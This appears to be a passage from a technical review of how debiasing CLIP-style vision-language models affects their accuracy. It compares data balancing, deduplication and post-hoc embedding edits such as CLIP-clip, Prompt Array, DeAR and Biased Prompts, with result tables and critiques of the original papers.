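When the data was balanced without proxies, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on car models, bird species and pet breeds, the most fine-grained classes in the table, compared with 0.2 on the other six datasets. The model learns its embeddings from scratch, so balancing avoids the edits to finished embeddings that should hurt such classes most. The model apparently learned more about cars and animals from the balanced data.

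### Zero-shot accuracy rose and retrieval fell

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Pets also rose on average, but retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K got worse. These results appear in charts without exact figures, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

They report p < 0.00001 for the effect on each metric, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched models with and without balancing using the direction and size of their differences. Three matched pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 even if all three differ in the same direction, so a value this small must come from pooling many configurations. It is strong evidence for the overall pattern but doesn't show that each row of the table is significant by itself.

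Worse gender recognition is unlikely to explain the loss in retrieval after balancing, even though many captions mention gender. The researchers had the models label people as "man" or "woman" in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, a dataset of people in more realistic scenes. They found no statistically significant difference between the original and balanced versions, though a small loss in gender recognition is still possible.

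### The balanced data had fewer people in it

To find the cause, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the training data before and after balancing. They looked at the objects and written text in the images, the length and vocabulary of the captions, and how well images and captions matched. Only the objects changed much. An automatic detector found about 25% fewer instances of "adult" after balancing.

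That is a large drop, given that M4 removed only 10% of the pairs. Girrbach and colleagues detected people in 29% of the LAION-400M images they could still download, and *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) reports 28% for CC3M, a smaller set of captioned web images. If the share in WebLI is similar, roughly seven in ten of the discarded pairs must have shown people.

M4's formula suggests a possible reason, although the researchers don't discuss it. Their demonstration used targets of 12% for men and 12% for women, so these are shares of all pairs, including those without people. Suppose that of 50 pairs involving doctors, 20 show a woman, 20 show a man and 10 show nobody. Men and women are balanced, but each group appears in 40% of the doctor pairs instead of 12%. To satisfy the formula exactly by dropping pairs that show people, M4 would have to discard about 18 of the 20 pairs with women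 and 18 of the 20 with men. Calculating the association only over pairs that show people would avoid this.

The loss of people from the training data fits the change in the scores, since people are common in COCO and rare in ImageNet. The researchers estimate that about 40% of COCO images have captions mentioning people, but this is probably a little too high because they relied on a list of keywords. Their own examples of matching captions include one about a cat that "grooms itself" and one in which "mom" appears only within "moment".

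They then tested this explanation by randomly dropping pairs with people in the image or text, without using M4. The more of these pairs they dropped, the higher the models scored on ImageNet, both 10-shot and zero-shot, and the lower they scored on COCO and Flickr30K retrieval (averaged over three runs). The random selection didn't try to separate gender from occupation, so the same gains and losses appeared without any debiasing. This is good evidence that removing pairs with people is enough to cause the pattern. It doesn't prove that this removal accounts for all of M4's effect. Testing that would require balanced data with the original share of people.

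Another useful test would be to score COCO captions with and without people separately. If the explanation is right, most of the loss should be in captions about people. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues don't report this split, but they recommend assessing tasks that involve people, such as describing actions, separately from tasks that don't, such as classifying objects. A single average over all their tests could show a gain even if searches for people got worse.

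### Keeping the people

One way to reduce the loss is to change the captions instead of dropping pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues made replacements such as "person" for "female" and "the person" for "she", which greatly reduced the effect on both classification and retrieval. They leave a fuller study to future work. But a model trained only on neutral captions would probably have little opportunity to learn what "father" and "mother" mean. It could still score well on COCO, because many captions can be matched from the rest of the scene.

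Another way to balance the training data is to change the people in the pictures. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, generated scenes with an image model and then filled in people of varied appearance, so that the same setting appears with different people. Fine-tuning CLIP on these images improved three measures of skew, including MaxSkew, by 40–66%, and performance on other tasks stayed similar.

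*SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) also used synthetic images to fine-tune CLIP. On Flickr30K, the debiased model was better than the original at finding the caption for an image and slightly worse at finding the image for a caption. Every added picture shows a person, so a shortage of people can't explain that small loss.

### A longer training run without the loss

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained two SigLIP models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, one on the original data and one on data balanced with proxies. SigLIP's loss classifies each combination of image and caption in a batch separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP's loss compares each image's caption with the other captions in the batch. This time the researchers first removed pairs whose image and text matched poorly, and each model processed 10 billion pairs during training instead of 1 billion.

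The balanced model scored higher on every reported measure. On ImageNet, 10-shot accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.4% and zero-shot accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. On COCO, Recall@5 rose from 86.0% to 87.1% for image-to-text retrieval and from 73.4% to 73.7% for text-to-image. On Flickr30K, it rose from 98.5% to 98.8% for image-to-text and from 94.3% to 94.9% for text-to-image.

To measure bias, the researchers showed the model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked it which person had a given occupation. After the training data was balanced, the gap between how often the model chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points for the most biased occupation on FairFace. The model still chose the same gender about 65% of the time, down from 69%. The gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP.

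The researchers suggest that better data and a better architecture can offset the harm that balancing does to quality. But the loss function, the data filter and the length of training all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them removed the harm. The longer training alone might explain it. Even with a quarter fewer pictures of people in the data, a model that processes ten times as many pairs during training processes 7.5 times as many pictures of people as the unbalanced CLIP models did. Separating these effects would require changing one factor at a time, with and without balancing. The researchers also trained only one model on each version of the data and gave no figures for the variation between seeds, so the gains of 0.3 points in particular could be chance.

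The data filter could also affect bias. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared many CLIP models and found that those trained on datasets filtered to improve performance tended to be more biased. Bias also often correlated with performance, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.8. So a developer who filters for quality may have more need for balancing. But a correlation across models with different training data can't show that reducing bias would lower performance.

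Google DeepMind later used M4's filtering techniques for a family of models that anyone can download. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, compared them with the original SigLIP models. These are the results for two sizes at the same image resolution, in per cent:

| Measure | SigLIP B/16 | SigLIP 2 B/16 | SigLIP L/16 | SigLIP 2 L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.7 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
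| ImageNet, 10-shot | 70.3 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| COCO text-to-image, Recall@1 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| COCO image-to-text, Recall@1 | 65.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Representation bias | 35.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 7.3 |

The L/16 SigLIP 2 model prefers "man" to "woman" for about 57% of random images, down from about 85% for its predecessor, and it is more accurate on all three kinds of task. This shows that a developer can use balanced data and still produce a better model than the previous one. It doesn't show what balancing contributed, because SigLIP 2 also has additional training objectives, such as writing captions, and data in many more languages. Balancing could easily have lowered accuracy by a point or so while these other changes raised it by more. Tschannen and colleagues don't report a measure of the link between gender and occupation, which is the harder bias to remove by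 fine-tuning.

The smaller SigLIP 2 model kept much more of its bias than the larger one, possibly because of how its training ended. After the main 40 billion examples, only the small models trained on another 4 billion, which an automatic method selected for how much the model could learn from them. If that selection was less balanced, it could have restored some of the bias, since the last tenth of training had a strong effect in the M4 experiments. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be less biased, but size may be a weaker explanation here because the original SigLIP models had almost the same bias at both sizes.

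### Choosing which duplicates to keep

Developers also discard training data to save money, and what they discard can change a model's biases. Slyman, Lee and colleagues studied this in *FairDeDup* using SemDeDup, an existing method for removing near-duplicate images. SemDeDup embeds all the images with a trained CLIP model and sorts them into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster, it finds groups of very similar images and keeps only the image in each group that is farthest from the cluster's centre.

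FairDeDup changes only which image to keep. The researchers wrote captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As the algorithm works through a cluster, it tracks how closely the images kept so far match each caption. From the next group of near-duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented caption. It does this separately in each cluster, so that keeping extra images of female nurses can't make up for a lack of female doctors.

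Slyman and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 model on LAION-400M and on two subsets, each half its size. In the table, ImageNetV2 is a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, and CIFAR-10 is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. A classification counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five predictions.

| Score, in per cent | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
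| ImageNet, top five | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| ImageNetV2, top five | 84.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10, top five | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100, top five | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Flickr30K, Recall@5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| COCO, Recall@5 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 62.6 |

SemDeDup and FairDeDup use the same amount of data, so comparing them shows how the fairer selection affects accuracy. Average classification accuracy was about the same, while retrieval was lower with FairDeDup, by 0.3 points on Flickr30K and 0.6 on COCO. This resembles the M4 results, but the same explanation probably doesn't apply, because FairDeDup favors images that match descriptions of people, so there is no obvious reason it would reduce the number of such images. With only one model per version, the differences may also be noise. The classification test is also lenient because it accepts the correct class anywhere in a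 model's top five, which makes it very hard to do badly on CIFAR-10.

FairDeDup mostly reversed the increase in bias caused by removing duplicates. On FairFace, gender MaxSkew@1000 was 0.123 with the full data, 0.153 with SemDeDup and 0.125 with FairDeDup. Race skew fell from 0.432 with the full data to 0.372 with FairDeDup, but age skew rose from 0.241 to 0.296.

A smaller test suggests why the effects on gender were modest. Slyman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from FACET, whose images have human labels. People not labelled as masculine made up 32.9% of the original data, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. FairDeDup can choose only among near-duplicates in the same cluster, so if male and female dancers fall into separate clusters, it can barely change the balance between them.

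## How much accuracy do methods that edit a finished model lose?

Few users of a CLIP-style model can retrain it on balanced data, so much of the research is on editing existing models. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four such methods that later papers still use as baselines. In early tests, the lighter edits lowered ImageNet accuracy by between half a point and five points, and the strongest lowered it by more than ten. Retrieval accuracy usually fell more than classification accuracy.

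Wang and colleagues published CLIP-clip in 2021, and Berg and colleagues published Prompt Array in 2022. In 2023, Seth, Hemani and Agarwal introduced their method in *DeAR*, and *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* introduced a projection method, Biased Prompts.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Accuracy tests in its first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-clip | Image and text embeddings | Images with gender labels | Text-to-image retrieval |
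| Prompt Array | Text queries | Labelled faces and captioned images | ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and text-to-image retrieval |
| DeAR | Image embeddings | Labelled faces | Zero-shot classification, including ImageNet |
| Biased Prompts | Text embeddings | Prompts only | Hair colour and type of bird |

### CLIP-clip deletes the most revealing numbers

To choose which numbers to delete, CLIP-clip scores each of the roughly 500 numbers in an image embedding by how much it reveals about gender. The score is the mutual information between the number V<sub>i</sub> and the gender label g:

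$$I(V_i;g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(V_i,g)}{p(V_i)\,p(g)}\right]$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of a value and a label occurring together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose half the images show men and half show women, and a certain number is high for 80% of the men and 20% of the women. "High" and "man" then occur together in 40% of the images, instead of the 25% expected by chance. The mutual information is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.19. It would be 0 if the number were unrelated to gender, and ln 2 = 0.69 if gender could always be determined from the number.

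CLIP-clip needs no training and little computation, but it scores each number separately. It would therefore keep two numbers that each reveal little about gender, even though they may reveal a lot in combination.

The labels may also explain part of the loss in recall, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. They used each image's captions to label it male, female or neutral, and the neutral images include those with no people, such as a photo of an empty street. A number that only distinguishes images with people from images without them therefore has high mutual information with the label, so CLIP-clip may delete it even though it doesn't help distinguish men from women.

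On Flickr30K, deleting 100 numbers reduced text-to-image Recall@1 from 67.2% to 63.9%, Recall@5 from 89.1% to 85.4% and Recall@10 from 93.6% to 91.3%. These losses of 2.3 to 3.7 points are a little larger than most of those on COCO. The deletion also reduced the share of men among the clearly gendered images in the top 10 from about 68% to 65%.

Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP-clip on images that Google returned for 100 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the average similarity of its name to the pictures of men and to the pictures of women. The gap shrank by 42% on average, from 0.0111 to 0.0064, although it grew for "doctor" and "police officer". They did not test classification, so the first evidence on ImageNet came from other researchers.

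### The price rises with the strength of the edit

Berg and colleagues re-ran CLIP-clip as a baseline for their own method, using a ViT-B/16 model whose embeddings have 512 numbers. They chose the numbers to delete with the gender labels of FairFace, where every picture shows a face, and tried three strengths. Berg and colleagues report these results:

| Numbers deleted | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr30K text-to-image Recall@5 |
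|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 68.1% | 85.9% |
| 22 | 0.122 | 67.4% | 82.6% |
| 112 | 0.073 | 64.6% | 78.5% |
| 256 | 0.056 | 55.8% | 63.7% |

The first 22 deletions removed almost half the measured bias and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, while the last 144 removed very little bias and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Each 0.01 reduction in MaxSkew came with a loss of about 0.06 points of ImageNet accuracy in the first step, about 0.6 in the second and about 5 in the third. The corresponding loss in recall also rose, from 0.3 points to 0.8 and then to almost 9.

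With an equal split as the target, the MaxSkew values correspond to about 63, 56, 54 and 53 faces of the more common gender in every 100. The step from 54 to 53 lowered recall by 14.8 points. Over that step, a second measure of bias, which compares the mix of genders with the target at every depth of the ranking, stayed at 0.023.

ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 0.03 points per deleted number in each of the first two steps. Recall dropped by 0.15 points per deleted number in the first step and 0.05 in the second. The numbers that carry the most information about gender therefore seem to matter more for matching captions than for recognising objects, as one would expect if many captions describe people and few ImageNet classes do.

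Recall fell twice as much in Berg and colleagues' test as in Wang and colleagues' original test, although both teams deleted about the same share of the embedding. Recall@5 on Flickr30K fell by 7.4 points when Berg and colleagues deleted 112 numbers, compared with 3.7 points when Wang and colleagues deleted 100. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used gender-neutral captions. The comparison is rough because they also used different images to choose which numbers to delete, and their model started from a higher score.

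Wang and colleagues use m for how many of the embedding's numbers are deleted, but the table by Berg and colleagues uses it for how many are kept, so results at the same m are not directly comparable. At m = 400, Berg and colleagues' model still had most of its embedding and a Recall@5 of 78.5% on Flickr30K. Wang and colleagues' original version had lost about four fifths of its embedding at m = 400, and its Recall@5 in pools of 1,000 COCO images was 25.4%.

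Any single figure for the accuracy lost with CLIP-clip depends on how many embedding dimensions the experimenter chose to delete. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting the same dimensions from both the image and text embeddings doesn't reliably debias the text.

### Prompt Array trains two tokens against an adversary

Prompt Array leaves both encoders unchanged and adds two learned tokens to the start of every query. Berg and colleagues trained these tokens against an adversary, a small neural network trained to predict the gender of the person in a photo. The adversary's only input is the photo's similarity to ten queries such as "A photo of a smart person" and "A photo of a criminal person".

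Training alternates between the two sides. For ten batches the adversary learns to guess better, and for the next ten the tokens change so that it guesses worse. If the similarity scores no longer depend on gender, the adversary can do no better than chance. To keep the scores useful for search, Berg and colleagues added the contrastive loss with which CLIP was originally trained. The tokens then minimise

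$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}$$

where the second term is the adversary's own loss, which grows as its guesses get worse. The paper prints a plus sign between the terms, but its text explains that the tokens should maximise the adversary's loss. The weight λ sets how much matching captions counts relative to removing bias, and the main experiments used 0.05.

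Without the contrastive loss, the trained tokens reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.233 to 0.073, the same level that CLIP-clip reached with 112 deletions. But Recall@5 on Flickr30K fell from 85.9% to 64.2%, compared with 78.5% for CLIP-clip, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.1% to 54.9%, compared with 64.6% for CLIP-clip.

Most of the loss in recall came from adding tokens to the queries, not from reducing bias. Berg and colleagues put two untrained tokens in front of the queries, set to the values that the text encoder uses for padding. This alone cut Recall@5 to 70.1% and accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.5% to 59.4%. Adding a third token cut recall to 64.5%. CLIP's training captions never began this way, so the tokens move every text embedding away from where it should be.

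The untrained tokens account for 15.8 of the 21.7 points of recall that the adversarial version lost, or almost three quarters. Adversarial training accounts for the rest, and it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 59.4% with untrained tokens to 54.3%. Berg and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the tokens, not the adversarial training, cause the damage.

Berg and colleagues also used the adversary to train larger parts of the model, again without the contrastive loss:

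| What the training changed | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Flickr30K Recall@5 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 | 86.1% | 66.5% |
| Two tokens | 0.073 | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Projection layer | 0.642 | 62.3% | 40.6% |
| Text encoder | 0.691 | 67.8% | 43.4% |
| Both encoders | 0.688 | 18.6% | 6.6% |

The projection layer is the last step of an encoder and maps its output into the shared space. Training the encoders changed only their last few layers. All three larger edits reduced accuracy and made the bias much worse. After training the text encoder, MaxSkew was close to 0.693, the highest possible value for two groups, so the top 1,000 faces for a neutral query were almost all of one gender.

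The adversarial objective may explain this. It rewards any change that makes the adversary guess wrong, whether the change removes a pattern or reverses it. If high scores for "smart" used to indicate men and now indicate women, an adversary that learned the old pattern will be wrong until it learns the new one. The scores still depend on gender, perhaps more strongly than before. With only two tokens, training is much more limited in the changes of this kind it can make.

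### Why Prompt Array's gain in recall isn't free

With the contrastive loss added, Prompt Array appeared to avoid the cost altogether. Recall@5 rose to 88.5%, above the original model's 85.9%, while gender MaxSkew fell by about half. Berg and colleagues also trained tokens with the contrastive loss alone, and this control gives a different picture:

| Training of the tokens | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr30K Recall@5 |
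|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens (original CLIP) | 0.233 | 68.1% | 85.9% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 54.9% | 64.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 68.4% | 90.6% |
| Adversary and contrastive loss | 0.113 | 67.6% | 88.5% |

The contrastive loss alone raised recall by 4.7 points, to 90.6%. Adding the adversary then lowered it to 88.5%. For users willing to train tokens this way, debiasing therefore lowers recall by 2.1 points. The same comparison on ImageNet shows a drop of 0.8 points, versus 0.5 points relative to the original model.

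The gain in recall came from training on data similar to the test data. According to the caption of the results table and the appendix, Berg and colleagues computed the contrastive loss on the training part of Flickr30K and measured recall on its test part. The two parts contain different photos, but both come from the same website and have captions in the same style. Tokens that suit this style raise recall on Flickr30K but may not improve search in other collections. The contrastive loss raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.3 points, which supports this explanation.

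The paper's main text names a different training set, "FairFace30K", which is almost certainly a mistaken combination of FairFace and Flickr30K. The name appears nowhere else in the paper, and FairFace has labels but not the captions that a contrastive loss needs. A reader who relied on the main text alone would miss that the training and test data are related.

Berg and colleagues didn't test retrieval on another dataset, such as COCO, which would have shown how much of the gain carries over. Their comparison with CLIP-clip on Flickr30K also favors Prompt Array, because only Prompt Array had trained on that dataset. At a similar level of bias, Prompt Array scored 88.5% and CLIP-clip with 22 deletions scored 82.6%. On ImageNet, where neither had this advantage, Prompt Array scored 67.6% and CLIP-clip 67.4%. A fairer test on Flickr30K would have applied CLIP-clip to the model with contrastively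 trained tokens.

Berg and colleagues trained tokens on gender in FairFace and found that MaxSkew also fell by 40% for race, and by 37% for gender on UTKFace. These results seem to come from the tokens trained without the contrastive loss, whose recall was 64.2%, because gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell by 69% in the same tests, which matches those tokens. The version with good recall reduced gender MaxSkew by only 52%, and the paper doesn't report how well its debiasing carries over to race or to other face datasets.

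### DeAR adds a correction to every image

Unlike Prompt Array, DeAR changes only the image embeddings. A linear layer takes an image embedding x and computes a correction r, called a residual, which the method adds to x. Seth and colleagues first trained a classifier to recognise race, gender and age from the embeddings of faces. They then trained the residual to make this classifier less certain and less accurate. Another part of the loss penalises the distance between x + r and x, to preserve the other information in the embedding.

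Even a small residual r can change how the model labels an object. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, adding r changes the image's similarity to a text t by t · r, which differs between classes. Suppose a picture of a tram has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a tram" and 0.25 to "a photo of a bus". If the residual subtracts 0.01 from the first and adds 0.01 to the second, the model labels the tram a bus. Training on faces encourages a small residual for faces but doesn't directly limit it for trams.

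For the CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 backbone, zero-shot accuracy fell on all three of these datasets:

| Dataset | Original | With DeAR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 58.08% | 55.84% | 2.24 points |
| CIFAR-100 (very small pictures) | 62.93% | 60.08% | 2.85 points |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 43.83% | 39.60% | 4.23 points |

The loss was largest on FER2013, where the model has to recognise emotions such as anger or surprise in faces. The score fell by almost 10% of its starting value, compared with 4% on ImageNet. Race, gender and age should be irrelevant to this task, but the residual learned to change the parts of an embedding that describe faces, so it may easily disturb information about expressions too.

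The text of the paper reports a gap of only 1.7 points on FER2013, which matches the average over the six models in the appendix. That average is a poor guide to at least two of the models, because one gained 3.28 points and the ViT-B/32 version lost more than twice the average.

The appendix also understates a loss on ImageNet. DeAR lowered the accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14 model from 71.22% to 66.43%, a loss of 4.79 points. The table lists the loss as 2.24, which is the figure for ViT-B/32, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row. ViT-L/14 actually lost more than twice as much as ViT-B/32, so a larger model doesn't always lose less accuracy.

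Seth and colleagues also found that the error rate on CIFAR-100's "man" class rose from 45% to 71%. This is the kind of loss to expect when a class depends on gender, but it explains little of the overall 2.85-point drop. Each class makes up 1% of the test images, so the extra errors on "man" lower the total score by 0.26 points. Even if all five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) had suffered as badly, they would account for only 1.3 points. The rest must come from animals, plants, vehicles and other things that have no gender, race or human age.

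Removing several attributes at once reduced accuracy much less than removing them one after another. When Seth and colleagues debiased for the attributes in sequence, ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.08% to 44.43%. That drop is more than twice the 6.7 points that three losses as large as the joint edit's would have added up to. A likely reason is that each new residual only has to stay close to the embedding it receives, which the previous residual has already moved, so the distance from the original can grow with every step.

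All of these scores are zero-shot, so they depend on how well the edited image embeddings still match the unchanged text embeddings. A few-shot classifier learns from the edited image embeddings, so it might compensate for a linear edit.

### Biased Prompts computes its edit from words alone

Biased Prompts needs no images, no labels and no training. It starts from the projection matrix given earlier, here called P<sub>0</sub>, and calibrates it with pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After the edit, the two prompts in each pair should have nearly the same embedding.

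Write w<sub>k</sub> for the difference between the two embeddings of pair k, and n for the number of pairs. The calibrated matrix is the P that minimises

$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|Pw_k\|^2$$

The first term keeps P close to the original projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. The problem has an exact solution:

$$P^{*}=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k w_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

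The matrix in the large brackets partly removes the directions along which paired embeddings differ, and it removes more of a direction when the difference is larger. With a single pair whose embeddings lie a distance d apart, calibration shrinks the direction between them to 1/(1 + λd²) of its length. At λ = 1,000, the value used in the classification experiments, only 0.4% of that direction remains if d is 0.5, and about 71% remains if d is 0.02.

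Calibration doesn't restore useful information that P<sub>0</sub> deleted, because P<sub>0</sub> still acts on the result and leaves nothing along the deleted directions in the final embedding. If the first prompts caused P<sub>0</sub> to remove some information about doctors along with gender, that information stays lost.

The researchers measured accuracy on two tests in which an irrelevant feature misleads the model. In CelebA, the model has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the irrelevant feature is gender. In Waterbirds, it has to tell water birds from land birds, and the irrelevant feature is the background. Each test has four groups, such as blond men or land birds on water. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the worst group, in per cent:

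| Test and backbone | Original | Projection only | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 82.3 / 75.9 | 86.4 / 61.4 | 84.4 / 82.2 |
| Hair colour, ViT-L/14 | 87.6 / 72.8 | 87.0 / 71.1 | 86.2 / 76.1 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 77.3 / 39.6 | 83.6 / 48.1 | 78.7 / 74.0 |
| Birds, ViT-L/14 | 84.4 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 61.4 | 84.5 / 68.8 |

The calibrated version raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by between 3 and 34 points. Average accuracy rose in three cases and fell by 1.4 points in the fourth. The projection alone was less reliable. On hair colour with ResNet-50, it raised average accuracy by 4.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5. The resulting figures, 86.4 and 61.4, also appear for birds with ViT-L/14, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

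These tests favour debiasing because the original model makes mistakes by relying on the feature that the edit removes. Before the edit, the embedding of the dark-hair prompt had a similarity of 0.83 to prompts about men and 0.78 to prompts about women. For the blond-hair prompt, the similarities were 0.77 and 0.85. The model therefore scored a blond man higher for dark hair because he was a man, and removing gender from the prompts corrects this. Telling a van from a lorry involves no such mistake, so an edit can't improve accuracy there in the same way and can only leave it unchanged or reduce it.

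Accuracy also depends on the strength of the calibration, λ. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, increasing λ from 200 to 1,000 raised the worst group's accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered the average from 80.8% to 78.7%. On hair colour, both rose slightly. As with CLIP-clip, results at a single setting don't show how accuracy varies across settings.

The calibration pairs also have to name the classes. With pairs such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", which don't mention hair, the worst group's accuracy on CelebA fell from 82.2% to 52.8%. Users can write suitable pairs for a classification test because they know the classes in advance, but a search engine has no such list because people can type anything.

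For image generation, the researchers tried a more general matrix. They calibrated it on 80 professions, left out P<sub>0</sub>, and tested it on 20 others. For these new professions, the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16, nearly as far as for the professions used in calibration, so a matrix can generalise from some jobs to others. The researchers didn't test whether it leaves prompts about cars or animals unharmed.

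*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* reports neither ImageNet accuracy nor Recall@K. Its retrieval test used only FairFace and measured bias, but not whether the model still found the right images. The ImageNet losses described earlier come from a later test by Zhang and colleagues.

Large models may lose little accuracy partly because the edit removes less of their bias. On FairFace, the calibrated edit halved gender MaxSkew for ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but barely changed it for the larger ViT-L/14, from 0.206 to 0.200. Race skew for ViT-L/14 did fall, from 0.768 to 0.461. The still larger ViT-H/14 lost only 0.4 points on ImageNet in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Larger models may also keep gender better separated from other content.

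## What do side-by-side comparisons show?

The four early papers used different models, test sets and debiasing strengths, so the losses they report can't be used to rank their methods. Later studies ran several methods on the same model and data, and three of them measured both classification and retrieval. Debiasing usually reduced text-to-image retrieval performance more than classification accuracy, but there were clear exceptions. The losses also varied a lot between studies. For example, the same method on the same backbone caused no loss in one study and lowered recall by almost six points in another.

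### Removing a matching bias from images and texts

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP-clip and Biased Prompts with a method of their own, joint removal. They treat every embedding as the sum of a bias part and a neutral part. A small network, BA, estimates the bias part of an embedding f, and the method subtracts it:

$$f_{\text{debiased}} = f - \text{BA}(f)$$

The same network handles images and texts, and CLIP's encoders stay fixed. Each training example pairs a photo of a face with a caption that names the person's group, such as "A photo of a female person".

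One training objective aligns the two biases. Forcing the bias parts of a photo and its caption to be identical could destroy other information, so the researchers compare them indirectly. They keep a queue of recent photos and captions. For each training pair, they compute how similar the photo's bias part is to every photo in the queue and how similar the caption's bias part is to every caption. They turn these similarities into two probability distributions, p(v) for the photo and p(t) for the caption, and minimise the average difference over the N pairs in a batch:

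$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(t_i)\,\|\,p(v_i)\big)$$

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If the photo's bias part resembles the photos of women in the queue, the caption's bias part should resemble the captions about women.

The other objective removes the bias. The researchers make a second version of each caption with the group swapped, for example "male" for "female". Training picks one of the two versions at random, and its debiased embedding has to match the photos in the queue about as well as the original caption did. This pushes the network to ignore whether the caption says "female" or "male" while keeping the rest of its meaning.

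On ViT-B/16, with FairFace as training data, joint removal gave these results. Recall@5 comes from a test with 1,000 Flickr30K images.

| Attribute removed | ImageNet accuracy | Image-to-text Recall@5 | Text-to-image Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 68.31% | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| Gender | 68.05% | 96.6% | 84.3% |
| Age | 68.34% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Race | 68.07% | 96.5% | 83.8% |

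Text-to-image recall fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points, although Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy and recall dropped by less than 1 point. Their statement is correct for the first two columns.

Much of this loss came with the objective that removes the bias. With the alignment objective alone, text-to-image recall fell by 0.3 points for age and 0.2 for race, but age skew barely fell and race skew rose slightly. For gender, alignment alone lowered recall by 0.7 points and MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.167, while the full method lowered recall by 1.2 points and MaxSkew to 0.080.

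Removing gender, age and race together lowered recall to 83.8%, the same as removing race alone. But it barely reduced age bias, with MaxSkew falling from 0.657 to 0.649.

### Losses on four backbones

The next table shows how removing gender bias affected four backbones. CLIP-clip and joint removal used UTKFace as training data. The three middle columns give the change in points, and the last column gives gender MaxSkew on FairFace before and after debiasing.

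| Backbone and method | ImageNet | Image-to-text Recall@5 | Text-to-image Recall@5 | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP-clip | −1.2 | −1.7 | −2.5 | 0.138 to 0.253 |
| ViT-B/32, Biased Prompts | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.138 to 0.094 |
| ViT-B/32, joint removal | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.138 to 0.108 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP-clip | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.218 to 0.133 |
| ViT-B/16, Biased Prompts | −3.2 | −2.1 | +0.6 | 0.218 to 0.161 |
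| ViT-B/16, joint removal | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.218 to 0.101 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP-clip | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 | 0.185 to 0.097 |
| ViT-L/14, Biased Prompts | −2.3 | −1.7 | 0.0 | 0.185 to 0.191 |
| ViT-L/14, joint removal | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.185 to 0.175 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP-clip | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.193 to 0.135 |
| ViT-H/14, Biased Prompts | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.193 to 0.172 |
| ViT-H/14, joint removal | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.193 to 0.155 |

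Joint removal lost the least ImageNet accuracy on every backbone. Biased Prompts lost the most.

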